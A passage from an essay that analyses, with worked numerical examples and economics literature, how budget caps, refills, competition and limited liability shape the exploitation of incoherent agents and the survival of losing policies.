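A cap also limits how much an exploiter can gain. Suppose a bookmaker must spend 20 to find the frost forecaster and work out how its forecasts conflict. With a stake of 100 and *D* at 0.1, one round brings him 9.1. Without refill, two rounds bring 17.4 and three bring 24.9, so he needs three rounds with the same agent to make a profit. If finding it cost 150, he could never recover the money, because the agent has only 100 to lose. But if its principal refilled the stake every month, he would be in profit by the seventeenth month.

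A principal who refills the stake may also replace an agent that loses too much, which gives the exploiter a reason to take less. If the principal would notice a loss of 9.1 but overlook a loss of 4, a bookmaker who takes 4 each month will have earned more by the third month than one who takes 9.1 once.

Small prizes can still attract an exploiter who can search cheaply. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a stake of 100, and one in a hundred has a conflict of 0.1. A program that tests each agent for 0.05 would cost 500 and find 100 targets, which yield a total of 909 in one round. A person who spent 5 on each test would need more than half of the agents to be exploitable to make a profit in one round. In general, a search is profitable when the cost of testing an agent is less than the share of agents that are exploitable multiplied by the prize from each. Cutting every stake to 10 would reduce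 the prize to 0.91, and the program would no longer recover its cost in one round. If the agents all ran the same software, though, finding a way to exploit one might be enough to exploit them all.

The exploiter may also need less information than the frost example suggests. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) describes a shopper who buys one unit of a first good and two of a second when their prices are 1 and 2. When the prices change to 2 and 1, the shopper buys two of the first and one of the second. Each basket costs 5 but would have cost 4 at the other prices. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, can sell the shopper each basket when the shopper wants it and buy the other basket at market prices. He ends with no extra goods and a profit of 2.

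Lanier and colleagues prove that the most an arbitrageur can extract in this way equals the shopper's smallest possible overpayment across all well-behaved utility functions. They also show that, in the long run, he can earn just as much per period on average without predicting each purchase, if he knows how often each set of prices occurs and how often the shopper buys each basket. A budget gives little protection here, since the shopper can overpay by a fifth without ever spending more than the 10 it allows.

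An exploiter eventually runs short of money to take if its victims don't get more. Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026) describes a hypothetical investor, Mr. X, who expects recent price movements to continue. In each round, two traders move a share price away from its starting point and back, and Mr. X loses 0.58% of his wealth. After 1,000 rounds, the traders have 99.7% of his money and must find someone else to trade with.

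### Exploiters who compete

The bookmaker in the frost example has no rivals. If another bookmaker offered the same tickets for 59, the agent would buy from him instead, and a third might offer them for 58. The bookmakers could also bid up the price of the promise, until the two prices were equal and the agent lost nothing.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a buyer who mistakenly believes that an apple will save his life and values it at $10 million. In a competitive market he pays the same price as everyone else, so his mistake costs him nothing. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him far more.

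Competition can similarly protect people whose preferences change over time. Laibson considers a consumer with 3 units of goods for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Today she gives each later day half as much weight as the present. Tomorrow she will give the last day half as much weight as tomorrow, but today she expects to weight those two days equally.

| | One trader makes all the offers | Traders compete |
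|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers her a stream she likes just as much as her current one and keeps the difference. Tomorrow he does it again, and she ends with less on all three days, having lost about 0.33 of her 6 units. When traders compete, she moves goods from tomorrow to the last day and then back, but at prices that cost her nothing. A consumer who foresaw her change of mind would be safe even from the single trader.

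Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In their competitive economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The proof requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the value she gets from one day's consumption does not depend on what she consumes on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives another condition that prevents such losses in a market. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that trading costs make money-losing sequences of trades possible, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

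Competition among exploiters works against the usual argument that selection removes incoherent agents because exploiters take their money. It relieves that pressure even without a cap. The surviving agents may still choose badly. In Laibson's example, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days and trades to 3, 2 and 1. She is worse off by the standards she holds on each of the three days, but she still has all 6 units, so a process that removes only agents who run out of wealth would not remove her.

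Competition fails to protect people in some markets. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, study borrowers who overestimate their future self-control. Lenders offer them a loan with a cheap option to repay early and an expensive option to delay. The borrowers expect to repay early, but then delay. Competition reduces the lenders' profits to zero, but the borrowers still underestimate the cost of credit and borrow too much. The model has no default, so nothing caps what they can end up owing.

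Heidhues and colleagues also explain why competing firms may keep the profits from hidden fees. A firm that earns a lot from these fees wants to attract customers with a low advertised price, or even a cash payment for signing up. But if the offer is too generous, people with no interest in the product will take the money and avoid the fees, so there is a limit to how low the advertised price can go. When firms have reached that limit, a legal cap on hidden fees directly benefits customers, because competition keeps firms from raising the advertised price to recover the lost income.

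Firms have no reason to teach customers to avoid hidden fees, so an agent exploited this way cannot rely on its exploiter's competitors to warn it. Suppose a bank account costs 100 a year to run, and half the customers pay a hidden fee of 60. Competing banks would charge 70 for the account, so careless customers would pay 130, while careful ones would pay 70 and take the small trouble of avoiding the fee. As Laibson points out, a rival that charged 100 with no hidden fee could explain the fee to everyone and still win no customers, because those who understood it would prefer to keep their current account and avoid the fee.

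Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery by asking one earlier buyer how it went. They show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 10 and pays 16 half the time. It is worth only 8 on average, but half the people who ask will hear from a winner and buy one. No buyer can lose more than 10 on a ticket, and some of them win, so each buyer takes a bad gamble rather than a sure loss. The small maximum loss does not end the sales as long as new people keep asking winners.

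### What incoherence costs without an exploiter

A well-informed opponent could take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) in one round. An agent that never meets such an opponent may lose much less, or lose money for some other reason. In the experiments in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, machine-learning models choose which new data to collect to improve their predictions, and there is no bookmaker.

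The models can rank their options with several formulas that agree for a coherent model but may disagree for an incoherent one. In one experiment, a model that used an approximate method of updating started with 25 data points and chose another 100, one at a time. With one formula, it ended up with worse data than if it had chosen at random, but with another it did almost as well as a model that updated exactly.

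A broader experiment compared eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial problems. Depending on the model, two formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. More incoherent models tended to have more distorted rankings, but the loss from a disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were and did not rise with incoherence. For example, two of the models were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement reduced the quality of later predictions more than eight times as much for one as for the other.

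These were decisions about collecting data, each made with a single update in view, so the result may not carry over to an agent that trades repeatedly. But it fits a general limitation of Dutch books, which can detect conflicts among an agent's forecasts but not errors that the forecasts share. If the frost forecaster put the chance at 0.6 today and expected to put it at 0.6 tomorrow, *D* would be zero and the bookmaker could not guarantee himself a profit. If the frost came only three years in ten, the agent would still lose, on average, half of what it paid for its tickets, whoever sold them.

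## When a cap lets a losing policy survive

Losses remove an agent only if they use up something it needs to continue. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms that make profits survive, whether the profits came from reasoning or luck, and that firms that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might call them wise even though they had only been lucky.

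To pass this test, a firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, so a wasteful purchasing agent can last for years among agents that waste more.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, quote Milton Friedman's 1953 version of the argument. Friedman wrote that a business that fails to maximize its returns usually shrinks, and lasts only as long as outsiders supply it with new resources. A principal who refills an agent's stake supplies such resources, so an agent with a losing policy can survive as long as the refills continue.

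A cap can therefore speed up selection or hold it back. A lower cap removes a losing policy sooner, unless somebody refills the stake.

### A small stake without refill

Suppose two kinds of bettor each bet 1 unit a round at even money. Good bettors win 55% of their bets and bad bettors win 45%. Each starts with a fixed bankroll and leaves when it is gone. A bad bettor loses 0.1 units a round on average and is certain to go broke eventually. A good bettor who starts with *s* units may also go broke, with probability (0.45/0.55)^*s*.

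| Stake | Average rounds before a bad bettor leaves | Good bettors who ever leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 37% |
| 10 | 100 | 13% |
| 20 | 200 | 2% |

A principal can halve the time that bad bettors last by halving the stake, but this also removes many more of the good ones.

A smaller budget has no such drawback with a money pump. Cutting the fruit buyer's budget from 100 to 10 removes the buyer after ten swaps instead of a hundred. A buyer with consistent preferences refuses the swaps, so it loses nothing to them, however small its budget. A small stake without refill is therefore a better test for sure losses than for bad gambles.

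Luck can also keep a bettor going for a long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. An agent's long survival is therefore weak evidence of a good policy unless we know how many agents started and how much each risked.

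Exit can even eliminate the better policy. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, Kuhle (2015) describes two ferries, one sound and one leaking. All the rational passengers board the sound one, while the muddled passengers split between the two. Each rational passenger has a better chance of arriving, but if the sound ferry sinks and the leaking one stays afloat, only muddled passengers survive.

In Kuhle's model, agents have to choose again in every period. If the better choice turns out right nine times in ten, a group that always makes that choice has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods. A large group whose members choose at random will always have some survivors. This result depends on all the rational agents facing the same risk at the same moment, with no safe option and no second chance. Where those conditions hold, a refill after a rare disaster could save a good policy.

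Blume and Easley report a related result by Dutta and Radner. Firms that maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while some other rules give a firm a chance of surviving forever. In the long run, nearly all surviving firms may be ones that did not maximize profits.

### How a cap slows selection down

Exit is sudden, but a policy can also lose ground gradually because its users grow more slowly than their rivals. In the replicator model, which economists took from evolutionary biology, a policy's share of the population rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly.

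Suppose a losing policy grows more slowly than a prudent one by Δ per round, with growth measured in logarithms. If *r* is the ratio of losing users to prudent users, then after *t* rounds

*r*(*t*) = *r*(0)e^(−Δ*t*).

A policy takes ln(99)/Δ rounds, or about 4.6/Δ, to fall from half the population to 1%, because its ratio falls from 1 to 1/99.

This decline takes about 51 rounds when Δ is 0.09, which is close to what the frost forecaster could lose in a round under the *D*/(1 + *D*) bound. If each firm instead gives its forecaster only a tenth of its money to trade with, and tops that tenth back up after every loss, the firm's disadvantage falls to about 0.009 a round and the decline takes about 511 rounds. If each round lasts a month, the cap lengthens the decline from just over four years to more than forty.

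Luck can lengthen the delay further. Suppose two firms compete, and events in the rest of their business make the gap between their growth rates vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.3. After *t* rounds, the losing policy has set its firm back by Δ*t*, while luck has typically moved the firms apart by 0.3√*t*. This setback outgrows the typical effect of luck after (0.3/Δ)² rounds, which is 11 rounds when Δ is 0.09 and about 1,100 when it is 0.009. By cutting the loss to a tenth, the cap makes the bad policy take a hundred times as long to show up in the firm's results.

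Blume and Easley are sceptical of replicator models of markets. They suspect that economists often choose the replicator equation because game theorists traditionally use it, and they doubt that it describes how people learn from one another. Their objection has less force here if the shares are shares of wealth, because the equation follows arithmetically when each policy's wealth grows at its own fixed rate. Using it to model imitation would require separate evidence about what people notice and copy.

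### Bold bettors and a refilled floor

The replicator model gives every user of a policy the same growth rate, but when a policy is risky, some of its users do far better than others.

Suppose two bettors can make even-money bets that they win 55% of the time. The careful one stakes 10% of her wealth each round, and the bold one stakes 50% of his. If each starts with 100, then wins once and loses once, the careful bettor goes to 110 and then 99, while the bold bettor goes to 150 and then 75.

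If a bettor stakes a fraction *f*, her wealth grows per round, in logarithms, by an average of

0.55 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.45 ln(1 − *f*).

| | Stakes 10% | Stakes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per round, in logarithms | +0.5% | −8.9% |
| Wealth after 100 rounds with 55 wins, starting from 100 | 165 | 0.01 |
| Average wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 100 | 270 | 13,150 |

The bold bettor has a much higher average because a very few lucky runs produce enormous fortunes. Each of his bets is good when its full costs and gains are counted, but he ruins himself by staking too much on it. The careful bettor stakes 10%, the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest, which Blume and Easley call the Kelly rule.

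If a bold bettor starts with 100 and has to leave once he has less than 1, he lasts fifty or sixty rounds on average. If a principal instead restores his wealth to 100 whenever it falls below 100, he never has to leave. His wealth is near 100 most of the time, and occasionally a run of wins raises it far above that.

In the long run, the share of bold bettors whose wealth exceeds the floor by a large factor *w* falls in proportion to *w*^(−κ), where the tail exponent κ solves

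0.55 × 1.5^κ + 0.45 × 0.5^κ = 1.

The solution is about 0.62, so among the rich, the number of bettors falls by a factor of only about four with each tenfold increase in wealth. A little over 1% of the bold bettors have at least 1,000 times the floor. The principal pays an average of between 6 and 9 per bettor per round to maintain the floor.

A sure loser with the same refill only returns to the floor after every round. None of its users ever gets rich, because the policy has no good outcomes to multiply.

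Whether the bold policy survives depends on whether we count bettors or wealth. Suppose there are 1,000 careful and 1,000 bold bettors, and anyone who falls below 100 is topped back up to 100. The bold bettors will always be half of the population, but they will eventually hold almost none of the wealth. This is because the careful bettors' fortunes typically grow by 0.5% a round without limit, while the bold bettors keep falling back to 100. One lucky bold bettor may still own more than everyone else combined for a while.

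De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that noise traders, people who trade on worthless information, could thrive as a group because a small fraction of them would get rich fast enough. Blume and Easley test this argument with a model of traders who bet on coins, and find that it holds only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, the noise traders' share of wealth eventually shrinks to nearly nothing. A refill keeps up the number of bold bettors without protecting their share of wealth.

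In models of whole markets, traders with more accurate beliefs tend to take over the wealth when they are as patient as the others and can bet on every event. Blume and Easley show that this can fail when some bets are unavailable, because an over-optimistic trader may outlast a well-informed one by saving more.

The lucky few may matter more because others copy them than because of what they own. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms had in common, since they often have no better way to decide what to do. In *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*, Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021) model what happens when people notice big successes more readily than failures and don't correct for this.

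Suppose a project gains 1 or loses 1, and succeeds 40% of the time. Firms decide one after another whether to try it. If they see every earlier success but only half of the failures, 57% of the results they see are successes, and the project looks profitable. Hirshleifer and Plotkin show that under such conditions a boom in a losing project may collapse after early bad news or last forever. If the firms saw every result, they would eventually abandon the project. In their model, the boom can last mostly because firms draw the wrong conclusion from the results they see, and to a smaller extent because they copy successful firms.

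The bold policy could therefore spread among people who know only the followers who became millionaires. A policy that leads its followers into money pumps is much less likely to spread this way, because it makes none of them millionaires.

### Budgets that turn out to be soft

A principal may announce a fixed budget and then refill it anyway, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) includes the economist Gérard Roland's account of what Kornai saw in socialist economies. State-owned enterprises never shut down, however much they lost. They kept demanding more supplies and hardly responded to prices, which led to shortages throughout the economy. Those shortages then shaped how managers, consumers and planners behaved.

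Gilles describes the soft budget constraint as a theory of survival and exit, and quotes Kornai's complaint that economists wrote much more about how organizations begin than about how they end. If every enterprise expects the state to rescue it, exit stops working as a form of selection.

A creditor can refill a losing policy's funds for reasons other than kindness or politics. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) describes a creditor that may finance a bad project because it cannot tell good projects from bad ones, and may keep financing it after discovering the mistake.

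Suppose a lender puts 100 into a project. A good project pays back 120 after a year. A bad one pays back nothing after the first year, but pays 130 after the second if the lender adds another 100. The bad project therefore costs 200 in total and pays 130. But after the first year, the original 100 is gone whatever the lender does, so adding another 100 to get 130 is now the sensible choice.

An entrepreneur who enjoys running his project, and would lose that enjoyment if it closed, can foresee that the lender will provide the second 100. He therefore applies for the loan even when he knows the project is bad. He would not apply if he expected the lender to refuse the second 100. Lending it is sensible by the time the lender has to decide, but the expectation that it will do so attracts bad projects.

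Dewatripont and Maskin find that decentralized credit can help lenders commit to refusing a second loan. A small bank, for instance, may not have another 100 to lend, and an outside lender who knows less about the project may not want to supply it. A state bank with plenty of money finds it harder to refuse.

The same problem could affect a firm that caps a purchasing agent's budget at 100. If the agent spends all 100 on a deposit for an order worth 150, and still owes 40, the firm will want to pay the 40 to get the order. An agent that often does this has, in effect, a larger budget than the firm intended.

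A money pump gives the principal no such reason. Spending another 100 on fruit swaps buys the firm nothing it didn't already have, so a firm that understood the swaps would stop paying for them. If refills keep a pump going, it is more likely because nobody has looked closely at the account, or because the same budget also pays for useful purchases.

### Losses that arrive too late

Exit can also fail to separate good agents from bad ones when the bad ones seldom lose. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a fund manager with no skill can produce a skilled manager's record for years.

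Suppose a manager runs a fund of 100 and wants to show a return 10% above that of a safe investment. He sells 110 options, each of which pays 1 if some unlikely event happens, and receives 10 for them. The fund now holds 110, enough to pay every option in full. If the event doesn't happen, the fund has gained 10%. If it does, the fund pays out everything. If the options are fairly priced, the event has about a 1 in 11 chance of happening.

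He can repeat this every year, and has a 38.6% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. Foster and Young suppose that his fund starts with $100 million, that safe investments earn 5% a year, and that he charges a common hedge-fund fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the excess return. He can expect to earn more than $40 million in fees over ten years. A manager who really could beat the safe return by 10% every year would earn more than $80 million.

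The manager has a loss cap of zero, since he keeps his past fees after the fund collapses. Collapses do eventually remove such managers from the market, but slowly. If a market starts with half mimics and half skilled managers, and nobody new enters, it takes about 48 years for mimics to fall to 1% of the managers left. Few investors can wait that long, and new mimics will enter in the meantime.

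Foster and Young consider several ways of making the manager share the losses. Paying his bonus only at the end of the ten years leaves him with an expected bonus of $43.3 million. Making him keep some of his own money in the fund does not deter him either if he cares only about his average outcome, because the options trade costs him nothing on average.

A penalty for poor results does not solve the problem, because any deposit large enough to deter the mimic also deters a skilled manager. Suppose each manager must deposit 10 for every 100 in the fund, and loses it if the fund fails. Over ten years, a skilled manager could have turned that 10 into 25.9 by investing it herself, measured relative to the safe return, so she will accept the job only if she expects fees of at least 15.9. The mimic has a 61.4% chance of losing his 10, an average loss of 6.1, and a 38.6% chance of collecting the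 fees, so he also needs fees of 15.9 to break even.

These results assume that the mimic does not mind risk. A cautious mimic might stay away, though Foster and Young point out that he could spread his risk by opening several funds under different names. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the version published in 2010, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their past returns alone. Investors would also have to see the managers' trades.

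Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, have more faith in making people bear their own losses. They argue that economists focus on how losses deter people and overlook how losses remove those who are not deterred. A bad driver who shares the danger of the road will eventually leave it and stop killing others. An unskilled forecaster who has to bet on his own forecasts will eventually go bankrupt. If somebody shields him from those losses, he keeps adding to the risks that others bear.

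In their account, exposure to loss works on cheats in the short run, because a cheat takes fewer hidden risks if he would suffer from them himself. Fools don't know that they are taking risks, so exposure helps only in the long run, when their losses remove them.

Foster and Young's mimic is a difficult case for Taleb and Sandis's argument about cheats because he is willing to hold a stake in his own fund. He is less of a problem for their argument about fools, since a collapse does remove him if investors never trust him again. Taleb and Sandis themselves say that exposure is necessary but may not be sufficient, and they mention overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and end up taking more risk. A loss cap also doesn't necessarily stop their filter from working, since an owner with limited liability who loses her company and cannot start another is still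 removed.

Principals may also select for hidden risk without meaning to. Parameswaran argued this about banks in a 2010 Macroresilience blog post, *Natural Selection, Self-Deception and the Moral Hazard Explanation of the Financial Crisis*. He was answering the objection that moral hazard had not caused the crisis, since the bankers had sincerely believed their banks were safe and had not been counting on a rescue.

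Parameswaran replies that nobody has to intend to exploit a government guarantee. If chief executives follow different strategies, some will borrow heavily to buy assets that pay well in most years and lose a lot in a few. Guarantees to creditors make the borrowing cheap, and the returns look excellent until a crisis. Shareholders mistake the returns for skill and promote the people who earn them.

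Suppose one executive earns 8 a year on each 100 of the shareholders' money. Another has a 95% chance each year of earning 15 and a 5% chance of losing 300. His bank loses 0.75 a year on average, but the shareholders can lose only their 100, so they gain an average of 9.25. He also has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss. The shareholders would prefer the second executive even if they understood the risk, and a good record makes them less likely to ask about it.

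He adds that sincere executives should outcompete cynical ones. Following the biologist Robert Trivers, he suggests that people who deceive themselves are better at convincing others, including shareholders and regulators. This part of the argument is more speculative than the rest. Selection on returns would favour the risky strategy whether or not the executives believed in it, and the post has no data on how shareholders choose between sincere and cynical executives.

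### When failure strengthens the prudent

Lenders can learn from failures if failures are common enough and borrowers cannot start again with a clean record. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, studied borrowers who have limited liability and whose project choices are hidden from lenders. Some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and others can choose between them. Borrowers with risky projects default more often, so the pool of borrowers with clean records improves over time.

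Suppose half the borrowers never default, and the other half default one year in five and repay nothing when they do. Lenders need to break even and refuse anyone who has defaulted.

| Clean years | Risky share of remaining borrowers | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.0% |

The falling interest rate also affects borrowers who can choose between projects. A new borrower pays 11.1% and has little to lose by gambling. After ten years without a default she pays 2%, and she would lose that rate if she defaulted. In Diamond's model, reputation may therefore do little to deter new borrowers from gambling when many of them are risky, but may deter the survivors later.

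The cap on the borrowers' losses doesn't prevent this improvement, because default still removes the risky ones. But if the government repaid the lenders and let defaulters borrow again, risky borrowers would remain half of the pool. The improvement would also be smaller if defaults were rare. If risky borrowers defaulted only one year in a hundred, they would still make up 47% of those who had gone ten years without defaulting. Investors face much the same difficulty with Foster and Young's mimics.

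A prudent competitor can also benefit directly from a rival's failure. In *Last Bank Standing*, Perotti and Suarez (2002) consider banks that gain market power when a competitor fails, especially if the regulator lets a solvent bank take over the failed one. A bank that expects this has more to gain from staying solvent.

The owner from the earlier example has more reason to play safe when a rival gambles. As before, her gamble fails half the time, and she plays safe only if her company's future is worth at least 20. Suppose it is worth 16 while her one rival is in business and 40 if the rival fails. If the rival plays safe, her company's future is worth 16, so she gambles. If the rival gambles, with the same even chance of failing, its expected value rises to 28, so she plays safe.

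She has even more reason to play safe if both gambles would fail in the same years. If she gambled, she would then survive only when her rival did, so she would never collect the 40. But if a government always rescues the rival, the company's future is worth only 16 to her whatever the rival does, so she gambles.

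## Legal limits on liability compared with caps set by a principal

A government rescue and a budget refill can both keep a losing policy going, but they follow different kinds of cap.

Limited liability shifts losses beyond the owners' stake to other people, while a hard budget prevents losses beyond its limit. For example, a prepaid card declines every payment above its balance. Limited liability and hard budgets also differ in who sees the losses and who can replace the agent.

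| | Limited liability | A hard budget |
|---|---|---|
| Losses beyond the cap | Fall on creditors or victims | Do not occur |
| A transaction that would exceed the cap | Goes ahead | Fails |
| When losses reach the cap | The company becomes insolvent | The principal reviews, refills or replaces |
| Who sees the loss | Creditors and victims, sometimes years later | The principal, if it reads its accounts |
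| Who can replace the agent | The owners, until creditors take over | The principal |
| Who prices the protection | Lenders and insurers, but not strangers | The principal, who bears every loss within the cap |

A budget limits only the losses an agent incurs by spending. If a firm gives an agent a budget of 20, the agent could spend it on solvent and store the solvent so badly that it leaks into a river and does 500 of damage. The budget keeps the firm from spending more than 20 through the agent, but liability law decides who pays for the damage to the river.

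### The gamble on a budget of 20

The company owner who gambled earlier put in 20 of her own money and borrowed 80. Suppose a firm instead gives a trader a hard budget of 20 and no way to borrow. He can choose between the same two projects at a fifth of the size. The safe one turns the 20 into 21, and the gamble turns it into 30 or 8 with equal chance.

The gamble is worth 19 on average, so the firm expects to lose 1 by taking it. The owner's put option was valuable because lenders bore part of the loss when her gamble failed. Here the firm bears the whole loss, so a firm that cares only about its average payoff prefers the safe project.

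The trader may want something else. Suppose the firm pays him a tenth of any gain and charges him nothing for a loss.

| | Safe project | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget at the end | 21 | 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Trader's pay: a tenth of gains | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trader's pay if he also bears a tenth of losses | 0.1 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

Under the one-sided bonus, the trader gambles, and the firm keeps 18.5 on average instead of 20.9. He again has a free option, but now his own firm gives it to him at its own expense. If he also bore a tenth of the losses, he would choose the safe project.

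How often the firm settles the bonus also matters. Suppose it resets the budget to 20 each month and pays the one-sided bonus monthly. The trader can expect 6 a year from gambling every month and 1.2 from playing safe. If the firm instead pays a tenth of the year's net gain, gambling every month brings him only about 1.0, because losses in bad months offset gains in good ones. He can still average at least 1.25, slightly more than he gets from playing safe, by gambling in January, then playing safe for the rest of the year if he wins or gambling once more in February if he loses.

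Principals therefore have a reason to avoid pay that rises steeply only for very good results. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* considers an agent who can add risk to the firm's output. When limited liability rules out the penalties the principal would like to use, the principal would prefer to give little reward for poor results and much more for better ones. But the agent could exploit such a contract by gambling, so the most profitable contract makes the agent's reward rise linearly with output when output is low.

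### When a principal replaces a losing agent

A principal who bears the losses can act as the selector, but it has to find the bad agent first. Suppose a firm expects to use an agent for *n* months. A bad agent would lose ℓ a month without a cap, so under a monthly budget of *K* it loses the smaller of ℓ and *K*. An audit costs *a* and reveals whether the agent is bad, and replacing a bad agent costs *r*. If the firm puts the chance that its agent is bad at *q*, an audit is worthwhile when

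*q*(*n* × min(ℓ, *K*) − *r*) > *a*.

Suppose the agent has 24 months left to run, an audit costs 60 and a replacement costs 240. If the firm knows the agent is bad, it should replace it if it loses more than 10 a month. If the firm thinks the chance of a bad agent is only one in ten, an audit is worthwhile only if a bad agent would lose more than 35 a month. A monthly budget of 30 keeps losses below that level, so the firm never audits, however easy the agent is to exploit, and a seller with a money pump can take 30 every month for two years.

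The firm may still prefer the low budget. It expects to lose 72 over the two years, a tenth of the 720 that a bad agent would lose. With a budget of 100, it would audit at once, and the audit and possible replacement would cost 84 on average. As long as 30 a month covers the firm's real purchases, the lower budget costs less, even though it lets the bad policy survive.

A visible breach can lead the firm to run an audit it would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a greedy seller tries to charge 40, the bank declines the payment, and the alert raises the firm's estimate of the probability that the agent is bad to one half. The audit is now worth 240 to the firm and costs 60, so the firm runs it, and the seller would have done better to keep taking 30.

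The firm also learns more from an alert about a money pump than from one about a bad gamble. A prudent agent never pays for a cycle of swaps that leaves it with the crate of fruit it started with, so one such cycle in the accounts is strong evidence against the agent's policy. But prudent agents sometimes lose on good gambles, and the trader on a budget of 20 wins half of his bad ones, so the firm may need many months of results to tell him from a prudent trader.

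Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, count reduced monitoring as an advantage of limited liability. Shareholders who can lose only what they invested have less reason to spend money watching managers and one another, and they can safely invest in many companies. They also argue that limited liability makes bad managers easier to replace, because a buyer can acquire a large block of shares in a badly run company and install a new team without risking the rest of its wealth.

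### Cutting an agent's scale after losses

According to *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026), Mirrlees showed that a principal with unlimited rewards and penalties can prevent an agent from shirking. In practice, limited liability restricts the penalties, since the law may guarantee the agent a minimum wage whatever the results. The principal can then threaten to take away only what the agent already has or expects to receive. Dismissal is a crude way to do this, so a principal who wants the agent to take care may prefer to make the agent's job smaller.

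In *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008) work out how a principal should use that threat when an agent runs a profitable operation that occasionally has a serious accident. The principal cannot see how careful the agent is and bears the cost of each accident.

Suppose a manager runs a plant of size 100. Skimping on safety is worth 5 a year to her and causes one extra accident every ten years on average. She will be careful only if each accident costs her at least 5/0.1 = 50. In general, if skimping brings her a yearly benefit *B* per unit of size and raises the yearly accident rate by Δλ, each accident must cost her at least *b* = *B*/Δλ per unit of size.

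The agent has no savings that the principal can take, but her contract promises future pay worth 80 to her today. After an accident, the principal cuts the promised pay by 50, to 30. A second accident could then cost her only 30, which is too little to keep her careful with a plant of size 100. It is just enough for a plant of size 60, so the principal reduces the plant to that size.

If the promise had been worth 120, the accident would have left her with 70 and the principal would not have reduced the plant. More generally, let *w* be the promised pay per unit of size before the accident. After the accident, the principal multiplies the plant's size by the smaller of (*w* − *b*)/*b* and 1. In this model, the principal reduces the plant only when the manager no longer has enough to lose.

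Each stretch without an accident raises her promised pay, and once it is high enough she starts to receive cash. The plant may also grow again. But immediately after the cut to 60, her promised pay is only the minimum that keeps her careful. Another accident then would wipe it out, and the principal would close the plant.

The manager in this contract is always careful, so her accidents are bad luck. The principal penalizes her for them anyway, because otherwise she would have no reason to be careful. Scaling back an agent after losses therefore preserves incentives, but it doesn't necessarily favour better policies over worse ones. If the operation can grow only slowly, its size is certain to shrink towards zero eventually, even though the manager never shirks.

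Biais and colleagues show that an insurer could enforce the same arrangement. The firm would keep a cash reserve and pay a deductible of 50 after an accident, while the insurer paid the rest. The contract would require the firm to shrink if its reserve ran too low. They suggest that investment banks could use the model to set limits on their traders' positions.

DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi (2014), in *Risking Other People's Money*, study a harder case in which a manager can divert money and also take a hidden risk of disaster. In the one-period version, suppose a success is worth 100 to investors, who must pay the manager a bonus of 20 to keep her from diverting the money. She can sell insurance against a rare event, which raises the chance of success by five percentage points but adds a 1% chance of losing 1,000. On average, the gamble brings in 5 and loses 10.

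The gamble raises her expected bonus by 5% of 20, or 1. Limited liability means that a disaster, which has only a 1% chance of happening, can cost her no more than her pay. To deter her, investors would have to pay her 100 even when the project does not succeed, so that she had 100 to lose. Preventing the gamble would save them only 5 on average, so they do better to let her take it.

A disaster costs less to prevent when it is more likely. If the gamble carried a 25% chance of losing 40, its average cost would still be 10, but base pay of 4 would deter her, and investors would gain by offering that pay. Capped pay therefore protects a bad gamble most when the disaster is rare and large.

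Investors can deter rare disasters more cheaply if they can later tell who avoided them. DeMarzo and colleagues contrast an oil company that has had no spill, and may just have been lucky, with a building that has survived an earthquake, which is evidence that its builder did not cut corners. If the manager in the example received a bonus of 100 for keeping the firm intact through a crisis that had a 1% chance of happening, the bonus would cost investors only 1 on average. They could pay it by giving her put options on companies that a crisis would ruin, which she could use only if her own firm was still sound, but the options would also give her a reason to bring those companies down.

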